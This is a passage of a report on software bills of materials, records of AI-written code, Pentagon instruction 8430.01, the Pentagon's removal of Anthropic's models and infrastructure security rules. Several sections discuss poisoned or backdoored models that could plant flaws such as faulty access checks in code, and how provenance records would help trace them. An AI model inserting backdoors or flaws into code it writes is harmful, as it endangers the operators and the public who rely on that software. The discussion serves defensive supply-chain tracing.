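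## Bills of materials and what they leave out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. A utility can use one to check whether its controllers contain a vulnerable version of a library, but an SBOM does not normally record whether a person or a model wrote any of the code.

### A small SBOM

An SBOM for version 3.2 of the controller firmware might list three components, shown here with shortened hashes:

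| Component | Producer | Version | Hash | License | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller firmware | The supplier | 3.2 | 7c1e… | Proprietary | Encryption library, network driver |
| Encryption library | An open-source project | 4.1 | a90b… | Apache 2.0 | Nothing |
| Network driver | A chip maker | 2.0 | 33df… | Proprietary | Unknown |

If somebody finds a flaw in version 4.1 of the encryption library, the utility can search its SBOMs for that name and version. The chip maker delivered its driver as a finished file, so the supplier can calculate the file's hash but does not know what the file contains.

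Ana's AI-written lines belong to the first row. They have no row of their own, because an SBOM lists whole components.

### From seven fields to 17

In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that promoted SBOMs in federal purchasing. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a list of seven fields that every SBOM should contain. The work later moved to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which released a draft update in August 2025. The final version, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out on July 29, 2026. The NSA, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries co-authored it.

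| Subject | Fields kept from 2021, some with new names | Fields added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | Producer, name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, license |
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author signature, SBOM version, data format name, data format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

The 2021 document called for listing only a product's top-level dependencies. The new one calls for every component, including the dependencies of dependencies, and a new SBOM for each release. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

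### What the fields show about origin

The Component Producer field identifies the organization that created a component. It replaces Supplier Name, which caused confusion because a supplier could also be a distributor. Each component has only one producer, and for open-source software this is normally the project or the organization that maintains it. The field does not list individual contributors. If a model had written the entire controller firmware, the supplier would presumably still be its producer, so a name in this field is not evidence that a person wrote the code.

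The hash is more useful for tracing because a utility can look for a build attestation with the same hash and follow it to the source commit. But the field covers executable files, and a library that the supplier has compiled into its firmware may no longer exist as a separate file.

The Generation Context of a software bill of materials (SBOM) records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build. MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026) describes six more specific types, the first of which lists components for software still being planned. The timing matters because a list made from source code can miss components that the build adds, while the accuracy of a list made from a finished file depends on how well a tool recognizes the file's contents.

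The SBOM Author Signature shows who signed the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since. "Author" here means the organization that compiled the SBOM, which may not have written the software. The tool fields name the program that generated the SBOM, so a coding agent could appear there without having written any of the product.

CISA lists all 17 fields in Appendix A, and none records that a model wrote a component or part of one. The rule about marking unknown information applies only to the listed fields, so an SBOM can meet the baseline without mentioning AI authorship. The one indirect route is the Component Identifiers field, which may include a commit hash. A utility could send that hash to the supplier and request its authorship records, but the hash is optional, and a buyer would have to ask for it.

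Models can also make an SBOM less informative by copying existing code. CISA recommends listing code copied from another project as a dependency, because the copy may contain the original's flaws. Developers can list it only if they know where it came from, and a model that reproduces part of a library may not name the library.

In CyberScoop's *The slow rise of SBOMs meets the rapid advance of AI*, Sounil Yu, chief AI officer of the company Knostic, describes telling a coding assistant to build software with no dependencies, and argues that this undermines SBOMs. Brian Fox, a co-founder of the software company Sonatype, calls a future without reused components "kind of insane". Fox is probably right that shared libraries will survive, but even with a partial shift away from them, code that used to be listed under its own name and version would become part of the supplier's entry. The shorter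 SBOM might make the product look safer than it is.

### The G7's SBOM for AI

On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", also known as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). It arranges them in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components, producer and data flows |
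| Models | 13 | Each model's version, producer, hash and training methods |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data's origin, sensitivity and license |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, time in operation |

The elements describe the components of an AI system and do not cover code that an AI system wrote. A program that uses a model to forecast electricity demand would need an SBOM for AI, even if people wrote all its code. The controller firmware contains no model, so it would not need one even if it were entirely AI-written.

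An SBOM for AI could still help a contractor judge its coding tools. It includes each model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. If one of those earlier models turned out to be poisoned, the contractor could check whether its tool used a model derived from it.

A bill of materials may be incomplete. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. It calls for suppliers to mark such gaps explicitly, because knowing what is missing is useful. Allan Friedman led the US government's SBOM work at NTIA and then CISA.

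Friedman and Nick Leiserson also criticize the G7 document. They argue that a list the G7 agencies describe as "not mandatory" cannot serve as a baseline, that fields such as security controls are open-ended, and that the agencies did not build the list on broad community input. Friedman told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that he liked many of the clusters but found many of them hard to measure or define consistently across organizations.

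The complaint that compliance is voluntary seems the weakest, since CISA's general minimum elements create no legal duty either. Vague fields are a bigger problem because two suppliers could describe their security controls honestly and still give answers that no program can compare.

The name adds to the confusion, because the TODO Group uses "AI-BOM" for the OpenFab project's attestations, which describe how a product was made. A contract that simply demands an AIBOM could therefore produce either attestations like these or a list of components. OpenFab also keeps its agent's operating instructions under version control so that people can review them.

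### Authorship data in CycloneDX and SPDX

Suppliers usually write SBOMs in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Both can carry authorship data, but neither appears to have a dedicated field for marking code as AI-written.

CycloneDX has a section called formulation, which describes how a component was created, built or tested. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* gives software build pipelines and the training of AI models as examples. A supplier could describe a coding agent's work there or in a free-form name-value property. The format also has citations, which identify who supplied a piece of information. A citation could show that an AI label came from an independent recorder rather than the developer, which would make the label more credible.

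CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for fall 2026. The new version will let organizations record what a coding agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. It will also cover the observed behavior of the delivered system. The announcement doesn't mention a field for recording which lines an agent wrote.

SPDX comes closer. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a draft of the standard, defines a property called originatedBy that identifies where or from whom something came. Its value must be an "Agent", which can be a person, an organization or a piece of software (SPDX, 2025). The draft also lets an SBOM describe a snippet of a file by its position. A supplier could combine the two to state that a particular coding agent wrote bytes 2,000 to 3,400 of a source file.

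This would be precise, but the positions would go out of date as easily as Agent Trace's line numbers, and the SBOM would have to cover source files as well as the finished firmware. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) notes that the file and snippet sections are optional in SPDX 2.3. Suppliers would also need to agree on how to use them. If each supplier invented its own label for AI-written code, a utility's software would probably ignore all the labels.

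### A recall, step by step

Suppose that a model's developer discovers that one version wrote faulty access checks from March through May. A utility has 400 controllers and wants to know which are affected. It has to answer five questions:

| Question | Record that answers it | Where the search can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which firmware does each controller run? | The utility's equipment inventory, checked against file hashes | The inventory is out of date |
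| Which components does that firmware contain? | SBOM | The SBOM leaves some out |
| Which source commit does each component come from? | Build attestation | Many components have none |
| Did the model write any of that source? | Session logs, line-level records or commit labels | Nobody kept them, or they are incomplete |
| Does that code contain the flaw? | Code review and security tests | The flaw takes a different form in each place |

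The utility finds 120 controllers running version 3.1, which the supplier built in February. They cannot contain code written in March, so the utility can rule them out. The utility should take the build date from the build record, because an SBOM's timestamp changes whenever somebody corrects the list.

Another 200 controllers run version 3.2, built in May. The supplier's session logs show that the model wrote Ana's code in April. A test confirms the flaw, so these controllers need a patch.

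The last 80 run version 3.3, built in August. The build date does not rule out code the model wrote, because an August release can still contain code from April. The supplier's line-level records show that its developers have since replaced everything the model wrote. But version 3.3 also contains a new release of the encryption library from June and a new driver from July.

The provenance records are incomplete because the library's developers label only some of their AI-written commits, and the chip maker does not share its commit history and may not know which models its programmers used. As a result, the utility knows that 120 controllers are clear and 200 are affected, but 80 remain uncertain. Without the supplier's authorship records, 280 would be uncertain.

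The SBOM is still useful without an authorship field. If it showed that version 3.3 used a library and driver released before March, the utility could clear those components by date, without learning who wrote them. For the controllers it is unsure about, the utility can question the chip maker, test the library and driver for the known flaw, or isolate the devices until it has an answer.

Even a recall of one faulty library version, which usually needs only the first two records, depends on a complete SBOM.

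### How accurate SBOMs are

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every dependency.

| Tool | Dependencies found, JavaScript (%) | Dependencies found, Rust (%) | JavaScript components with a hash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
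| cdxgen | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| Syft | 43.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Trivy | 32.7 | 83.9 | 0 |

Much of the JavaScript gap arises because Syft often leaves out dependencies that only developers need, such as testing tools, and Trivy tries to do so by default. That is reasonable for a list of what a product contains, but an attacker can use a testing tool to get into a developer's computer or the build. The researchers argue that a buyer may need lists of both kinds of dependency and should be able to tell them apart.

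The results were much worse without lockfiles. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a buyer could mistake for evidence that a program has no dependencies. An empty SBOM can be valid CycloneDX, because the only required top-level fields are the format's name and version.

Other tests confirm that the tools' results depend heavily on the information a project provides. Syft and Trivy matched the lockfiles completely in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025). *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) included less orderly projects, and every tool it tested found fewer than 58.5 percent of the dependencies.

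The results for C matter most for control software. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared SBOM generators from GitHub and Microsoft on 1,000 popular C projects. Only 52.5 percent of the components that either tool reported appeared in both lists. The researchers did not establish which tool was right for C, but they checked samples in three other languages, where the better tool found between 66 and 98 percent of the components.

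SBOM tools do especially badly on the field that names a component's supplier. None of the GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined contained all seven of the 2021 fields, because the supplier's name was missing. The three tools that Prado and colleagues studied never filled it in either. CISA's new definition of the producer may be clearer, but tools still need a source for the name.

Some code never reaches the inventory because it did not arrive as a package. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) examined popular container images, which bundle a program with the files it needs to run. Package records left out an average of 30 percent of an image's files, and no image was fully covered. Most of the missing files are probably harmless. Narrowing the search to those that could affect how the program runs or that contained secrets such as passwords left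 about 1 percent of all files.

They also found 57 plugins for Jenkins, a program that automates builds, that contained a different version of a library from the one they declared. An SBOM based on the declaration could list a safe version while the plugin contained a vulnerable one. These findings cover container images and plugins, not substation controllers, but industrial suppliers also copy and bundle code.

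CISA expects buyers to be able to rule out a new vulnerability in a product if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete, and the minimum elements include no test for missing components. CISA places checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the document's scope and suggests that organizations use tools that analyze finished software. TechInformed points out that the new signature and hash fields do not validate the inventory as a whole.

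A utility could analyze the firmware with a second tool and ask the supplier about any differences from the bill of materials. This would catch some omissions, but the tool might not recognize a library that the supplier had renamed or a model had partly rewritten.

### Who asks for SBOMs

Most software companies still do not provide software bills of materials (SBOMs), and most customers do not ask for them, according to CyberScoop. Fox said surveys showed that only 30 percent of people were doing anything about SBOMs, largely because they are optional. Company lawyers often do not want to disclose more than they must, since an SBOM can reveal old vulnerabilities or violations of open-source licenses.

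Friedman says the 2021 executive order was meant to require SBOMs from federal suppliers through the government's main purchasing rules. But neither the standards agency NIST nor the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) fully defined the requirement. It ended up as part of an attestation form, in which a software producer promised that it followed secure development practices. Unlike a build attestation, this promise does not describe a particular file.

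OMB began requiring agencies to obtain these promises in 2022 and ended the requirement on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real security investment. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but they now decide what assurance to ask of suppliers. They may continue to use the form and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. For cloud services, such a contract should call for an SBOM of the running system.

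The expansion to 17 fields six months later did not restore the old mandate. The federal government now describes a good SBOM in more detail than before, but no general rule requires its civilian agencies to obtain one. Some sectors have their own rules. Medical device makers must include an SBOM when they apply for US approval, and the EU will require SBOMs for a much wider range of products from December 2027.

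Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with contracts or regulations that require the producers of AI systems to know what is in their products, record what they do not know, and answer questions when a new risk appears. This would not depend on agreement about fields. The same duty could apply to ordinary software and cover the models that wrote it, which is what the utility needed to ask the chip maker about. However, customers would again have to rely on a company's promise that its internal records exist. Friedman and Leiserson suggest outside certification and penalties for false claims as safeguards, and see the duty as a step towards giving customers the records themselves.

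## What defense and infrastructure rules require

Since September 8, 2026, Pentagon software projects have had to record which AI models they use to write or test code. The requirement is one paragraph of Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The main laws and standards for power grids and industrial plants have no rules specifically for AI-written code, although some affect it indirectly.

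### The Pentagon's software instruction

The instruction covers all software that the military services and defense agencies develop, buy or operate, including firmware and cloud services, at any price and at any stage of its life. It therefore applies to a weapon's control program that entered service 20 years ago.

Software developed with research or prototype funding is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Teams can build prototypes quickly with coding agents, and the instruction does not require exempt teams to keep records. A project could therefore leave the exempt phase with most of its code finished and nobody sure which models wrote it.

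The Director of National Intelligence's rules still govern intelligence agencies' information systems, and the most secret programs receive additional guidance. Any other office can request an exception through a Pentagon website. The instruction lists no grounds for granting one, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is.

Paragraph 3.5.b requires an accurate SBOM for all of this software, which is more than any general rule requires of civilian agencies. Offices must generate SBOMs for custom software and obtain them for commercial products. Paragraph 3.5.c requires a secure, automated build that produces a machine-readable history of the software's origin, along with attestations that others can check cryptographically. It does not mention SLSA or set a level of assurance. The chief information officer is to publish the accepted formats separately, and much of the requirement's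 effect will depend on how strict they are.

The build rule also fits commercial software badly. Defense offices must "produce" all covered software with a secure build, but covered software includes products they only buy. The Pentagon can ask Microsoft how it built Windows, but it cannot run the build itself.

Paragraph 3.6 deals with AI. It encourages teams to use AI for software development, but AI-generated code counts as "unverified input". Programmers take a similar attitude to data from an unknown user, which a program should check before acting on it. The main requirements leave a good deal to the offices that apply them:

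| Subject | Requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Developers and their teams are fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI | How to divide blame within a team |
| Critical functions | A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions | Which functions are critical |
| All AI-generated code | It needs the same or similar review and security testing as manually written code | Whether the reviewer must be a person |
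| Coding tools | Teams may use only approved tools for the department's own software, and authorities must be able to audit their use | How long to keep the audit records |
| Record of AI use | Projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software | Which code each model wrote |

The human approval rule apparently allows an AI reviewer to handle changes outside the critical functions, provided that manually written code receives similar treatment. But code that no one has labeled critical can still contain serious flaws. An office might easily omit from its list of critical functions code like the error log that exposed personal data in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

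Teams must also explicitly review AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, for security vulnerabilities before adding it to a code base. The rule is sensible, since reviewers given a similar instruction found far more flaws in that experiment.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes the accountability clause as a sign that personnel could be "on the hook" if something goes wrong. That gives developers a reason to check a model's work, but it could also give them a reason to hide the model's involvement if they expect harsher treatment for accepting a model's mistake than for making their own.

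### A record of models without a record of lines

Paragraph 3.6.f requires projects to include a record of AI use in the same evidence package as the SBOM, so that officials can assess risks and trace "AI-driven components". The paragraph does not require a list of lines, files or commits, so a project could probably comply with a short list of model names and versions.

Even a short list could be useful. Suppose that the Pentagon has 200 programs of a million lines each and learns that one version of a model writes faulty access checks. The records show that 30 of the programs used that version, and it wrote 5 percent of their code:

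- Code to search without the records: 200 million lines
- Code to search with the records: 30 million lines
- Code the model actually wrote: 1.5 million lines

The records cut the search by 85 percent, but 95 percent of what remains is irrelevant. Narrowing it further would require commit labels, session logs or line-level records like those Git AI keeps. The instruction does not prohibit any of these, and an office that reads "traceability" strictly could demand them. Audit records from approved coding tools might also help, though the instruction does not connect them to the finished code.

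The required record also omits the coding tool's name and version. If an attacker tampered with a tool, as happened to Amazon Q, a list of models would not show which programs had used the bad release.

The dataset requirement is harder to interpret. The glossary does not define a "significant" dataset, and the phrase could mean a model's training data or data a team used in its own tests. If it means training data, a team that uses a closed commercial model will rarely have much to report.

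It is also unclear how far the requirement to record models extends beyond the Pentagon's own projects. The instruction binds defense offices, which must pass its requirements on to contractors through contracts. It specifies contract terms for some subjects, such as access to data on a team's performance, but not for the record of models. The requirement applies to "software efforts", an undefined term that may not include a company selling the same product to everyone. Older software is also covered, but a team cannot list the models behind a patch from 2024 if nobody wrote them down.

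### Earlier guidance for software teams

The Pentagon working group AI4SDLC (AI in the software development lifecycle) publishes advice for military software teams on code.mil. Its guide to coding agents, the Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, refers to draft instruction 8430.AA, which apparently became 8430.01. The working group expected the draft to introduce an AI bill of materials and advised teams to start tracking their AI use before the rule was final.

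The guide describes a fuller record than the one the Pentagon adopted. Besides models and training data, its AIBOM would cover "behavioral definitions", the standing instructions that determine an agent's role and limits. Someone who alters them can change what an agent writes without touching the model. The final instruction omits these definitions but adds model versions. The guide also advises teams to start the chain of custody when AI generates something, and to treat every AI-generated item that enters a controlled repository as a supply chain event. That would come much closer to a record of individual changes.

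The guide has a scale for deciding what an agent may do on a particular task:

| Level | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Decides independently |
| 1 | Draft code or text | Makes the changes by hand |
| 2 | Propose a specific change and a test plan | Approves or rejects it |
| 3 | Run commands in a restricted environment | Monitors the work and can reverse it |
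| 4 | Open a pull request | Decides whether to merge it |
| 5 | Merge or deploy code by itself | Watches for problems |

The working group recommends levels 1 and 2 for general use, and levels 0 and 1 for teams with more sensitive data until they have tested their safeguards. It advises against level 5 in most environments. It would allow level 4 for routine dependency updates, which are well defined and easy to check, unless they affect a security library or create a licensing conflict. The group is still reviewing the scale and may change it.

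The levels could make authorship records easier to keep. At level 4, the agent opens the pull request, so its involvement is visible from the start. At level 1, a developer copies the model's draft into the code by hand, which keeps a person in control but may leave no record that a model was used. A rule that pushes teams toward the lower levels could therefore reduce the risk of losing human control but make provenance harder to track, unless the tool also logs its drafts.

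The guide is more direct than the instruction about the limits of human approval. It warns that if reviewers can't keep up with the volume, their involvement becomes "compliance theater, not assurance". It recommends that teams track how much they review relative to AI output, but the instruction sets no such measure. An office could meet the instruction's approval rule with a reviewer who clicks through 50 changes in an afternoon. The shortage of review time at the company He and colleagues studied suggests that this is a realistic danger.

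The two documents also assign responsibility differently. Under the guide, the person who reviews and approves AI-generated work is accountable for it, and on contracts responsibility rests with government officials such as contracting officers and program managers. The instruction makes developers and their teams responsible, though it adds that using AI does not relieve the government of responsibility. The guide's approach suits contractors' code better because the official who accepts a delivery can also refuse it, but that official may never have seen the source code.

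Allied rules offer less guidance on AI-written code. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It explains how defense teams should apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI-enabled services and capabilities. Ordinary firmware written with AI assistance may not count as an AI-enabled capability, so the directive may not apply to it.

### The removal of Anthropic's models

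In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's AI from its own systems and its contractors' defense work. The dispute began when the department asked Anthropic to lift all restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic kept two restrictions, which barred use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

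On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The department later narrowed the contractor ban to using Anthropic's products for defense contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

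A March 6 memo gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and required contractors to stop using them on defense work within the same period. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions. She would consider them for critical national security operations with no viable alternative. A nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to September 29, and dropped the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk.

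On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find all use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1. Breaking Defense notes that even the inventory could be difficult, because a company may not know that a partner's application relies on Claude.

Contractors do not seem to have been required to find code that Claude had already written for them. The laboratory's memo concerned products and services "provided by Anthropic". An application that sends requests to Claude clearly uses such a service, but it is not obvious that a radar program does so because it contains a function a developer accepted from Claude last year. No public order appears to mention code of this kind.

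The government's position in court supports the same conclusion. Hegseth had based one designation on Section 3252, a law against sabotage of national security systems. The Justice Department said that this designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for such a system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The Pentagon could prohibit that use only on another basis. The removal memos apparently went further than the designation, since they told contractors to stop all use of Anthropic's products on defense work.

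The legal definitions help to explain this. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the designation covered any Anthropic product or service that met the relevant definition, not just Claude. But the regulation is mainly about technology bought for inclusion in a national security system. It can also cover equipment that a contractor uses, if the contract requires it or the work depends on it significantly. It excludes equipment that is only incidental to the contract, which would probably include a coding tool that developers choose for themselves.

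The remedy therefore does not match the stated danger. The Pentagon's official reasons for the designation included the possibility of hidden backdoors in the model. If a model had been writing backdoors, they would remain in contractors' code after the model was gone, and an order that covered only the model would miss them.

There is no public evidence of a backdoor in the models Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not access or alter its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. That finding does not rule out a backdoor planted before delivery.

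The removal is still useful practice for responding if a model turns out to be compromised. The laboratory's contractors had 23 days to report their use of Anthropic's products. In that time, a company could check its subscriptions and search for connections to Anthropic's servers. Finding the code Claude had written would have been a much bigger job, and it might have been impossible without records from when the code was written.

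Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27, the California court ruled that the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful and amounted to retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The appeals court found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that one judge dissented.

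### Chinese open-weight models

A ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be harder to enforce than a ban on Anthropic's models. A contractor can run an open-weight model on its own computers without an account with the developer or a connection to the developer's servers. Another company may also have retrained the model and sold it under a new name.

In a November 20, 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendation does not bind contractors. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs warned that removing the models later would take years and called for stronger American open models.

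One of the chairs' examples was the company that makes Cursor, so the recommendation is directly relevant to AI-written code. A developer could use an American coding tool without realizing that it runs on a Chinese model. A record that listed only "Cursor" would not help a contractor comply with a ban, and even the model's name might not be enough without its lineage.

Such a ban can be justified without proof of sabotage, because a buyer may not want to rely on a supplier that a rival government can pressure. But the evidence about the code is weak, since CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek-R1 probably have an innocent explanation. Lawmakers who adopt the recommendation will also have to decide what to do about code that these models have already written. Leaving it in place will repeat the mismatch in the Anthropic case, but most suppliers will have no reliable way to find it if lawmakers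 order its removal.

### Can a buyer ban AI-written code?

Sandelin argues that a ban on all AI-written code in defense purchasing is unenforceable, partly because of the supply chain. A supplier that never uses a coding tool still delivers an operating system and libraries that contain AI-written code, and its development tools are themselves partly written by AI. The buyer also can't identify AI-written code by reading it, because a function is the same text whoever wrote it.

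Sandelin also argues that developers who ignore a ban finish their work faster, and that employers reward them for it with promotions and bonuses. A ban therefore leads developers to hide their AI use, so nobody logs it or gives the code suitable review. Sandelin concludes that a ban leaves an organization less able to manage the risk than permitting the tools would.

Much of this argument is correct. In the Black Duck survey, most organizations that ban AI assistants admitted that their developers used them anyway. The bricklayer comparison is too pessimistic, because detectors can recognize some AI-written code, but they are too unreliable for enforcing a ban. A contractor probably could not deliver a modern command system without any AI-written dependencies.

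A buyer could avoid the last problem with a narrower ban that covers only the code a supplier writes for the contract. The supplier could develop a small safety component on isolated computers without AI coding tools and check everything that enters the network. Someone could still type in code from a phone, but that is slow enough to discourage routine use. Such a ban might be practical for a few thousand lines that protect a switch or a reactor. It may not be worthwhile, though, since a mathematical proof or thorough testing might do more for safety than excluding AI.

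A contract can also require a supplier to certify that it used no AI, so enforcement does not depend entirely on inspecting the code. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money. Developers know which tools their colleagues use and could report a false certification. Whistleblowers would not catch every violation, but the threat of being reported might change the incentives Sandelin describes, at least for managers who now tolerate violations. The threat is weaker when a developer has hidden the tool from the company too, because the company would not have lied knowingly.

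Permitting AI-written code with records still seems the more practical choice for most software. Sandelin recommends demanding provenance records from suppliers, even though they will be imperfect, because they would narrow the search if a model were compromised. In the same article, published in March 2026, Sandelin complained that nobody in the supply chain had an incentive to keep such records. Less than six months later, the Pentagon's instruction created an incentive, though only for a list of models.

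The instruction still imposes a partial ban, since teams may use only approved tools for the department's own software. This is easier to obey than a total ban because developers have a legal alternative. But it could fail for the same reason as a total ban if the approved tools are much worse than those developers can use at home.

### Rules for power, water and industry

Different rules apply to infrastructure operators. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) cover the power grid. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for manufacturers and plant operators. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems, and IEC 61508 covers functional safety,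 which is the ability of equipment such as an emergency shutdown system to work correctly when needed.

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other agencies published advice on AI, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

| Rule | Treatment of AI-written code | Binding? | Effect on old equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
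| Cyber Resilience Act | No separate rule | Yes, for products sold in the EU | Little, unless somebody substantially modifies it |
| NERC CIP | No separate rule | Yes, for grid operators | Covers software changes to the more important systems |
| IEC 62443 | No separate rule | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | Manufacturers can apply it to existing products |
| IEC 61508 | No separate rule, but it covers development tools | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | Applies when somebody modifies a safety system |
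| Principles for AI in operational technology | Concerns AI that operators use, not code that AI wrote | No | Includes AI added to existing plants |

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, check third-party components, fix vulnerabilities during a support period and keep an SBOM of at least the top-level dependencies. They must give the SBOM to the authorities on request but need not publish it. The law exempts products made exclusively for defense or national security.

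A manufacturer has the same duties whether a person or a model wrote the code, so it cannot escape them by blaming a coding tool. But these duties do not create a record of which code a particular model wrote. A manufacturer might keep such a record anyway, since it would help show which products a newly discovered flaw affects.

The law will be slow to affect equipment already in use. A substation controller sold before December 11, 2027 falls under most of the new duties only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date, and a security update does not normally count. A vendor could therefore send AI-written patches to an old controller for years without bringing it under the law's design rules. The reporting duty does cover older products, so a utility may still benefit from warnings about attacks on them.

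NERC's standards are mandatory in the United States and apply to grid operators, not to the manufacturers of their equipment. CIP-013 requires operators to have a plan for supply chain risks when they buy systems of high or medium importance to the grid. The plan must cover how vendors disclose vulnerabilities and how the operator will verify that software is authentic and intact. Operators do not have to renegotiate existing contracts.

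CIP-010 is more useful for old equipment. Before operators change the software on an important existing system, they must verify the new software's source and integrity if a method is available. A utility could meet this requirement for a firmware update by checking the vendor's signature and comparing hashes. The update would pass whether Ana or an agent wrote it. These rules protect well against forged updates, but they do almost nothing to stop a flaw that the vendor signed without noticing. Many smaller substations fall outside both requirements.

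Water systems in the United States have lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their equipment, including electronic and automated systems. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in water system inspections, but it withdrew the order that October after several states and industry groups challenged it in court. Neither measure gives a small utility much power to demand code authorship records from a manufacturer.

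The part of IEC 62443 most relevant to AI-written code is 62443-4-1, which sets requirements for how manufacturers develop secure products. Manufacturers must review code, test its security, control the risks of outside components and provide a way to check the integrity of files. The 2018 edition predates coding agents, but its requirements apply to code from any source. A buyer who wants a record of which models wrote the code would have to add that requirement to the contract.

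The guidance on AI in operational technology mainly covers models that help run a plant, for example by predicting when a pump will fail. It warns against letting language models make safety decisions and advises operators to ask vendors how their products use AI. A vendor could truthfully answer that its product doesn't use AI even if AI had written the firmware, so the operator would have to ask separately how the vendor uses AI in development.

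IEC 61508 probably comes closest to a rule on origin, although its current edition dates from 2010. It classifies software development tools by the harm they could do. A plain text editor is in class T1 because it doesn't itself generate anything that goes into the running program. A testing tool is in T2 because it could fail to reveal a fault. A compiler is in T3 because its output becomes part of the program and could introduce a fault.

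A coding agent seems to belong in T3. The standard's example of a T1 editor excludes tools that generate code automatically. A team could argue that an autocomplete tool is only an elaborate text editor, since a developer accepts each suggestion, but that argument is much weaker for an agent that writes whole files.

For a T3 tool, the team needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. This evidence is difficult to get for a language model, which has no exact specification for the code it should produce and may produce different output for the same prompt. Without it, the team must have effective measures to control any failures that faults in the tool could cause. Independent testing and mathematical proof might serve, if the assessor accepts them.

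The standard also requires a record for each item that such a tool generates, identifying the tool and its version, the items it was used for, and the settings. If assessors apply this to coding agents, a manufacturer of safety equipment would have to keep a more detailed record than the Pentagon requires, because the record would link a tool to particular files. It might still omit the model behind the tool, because the 2010 edition predates coding agents.
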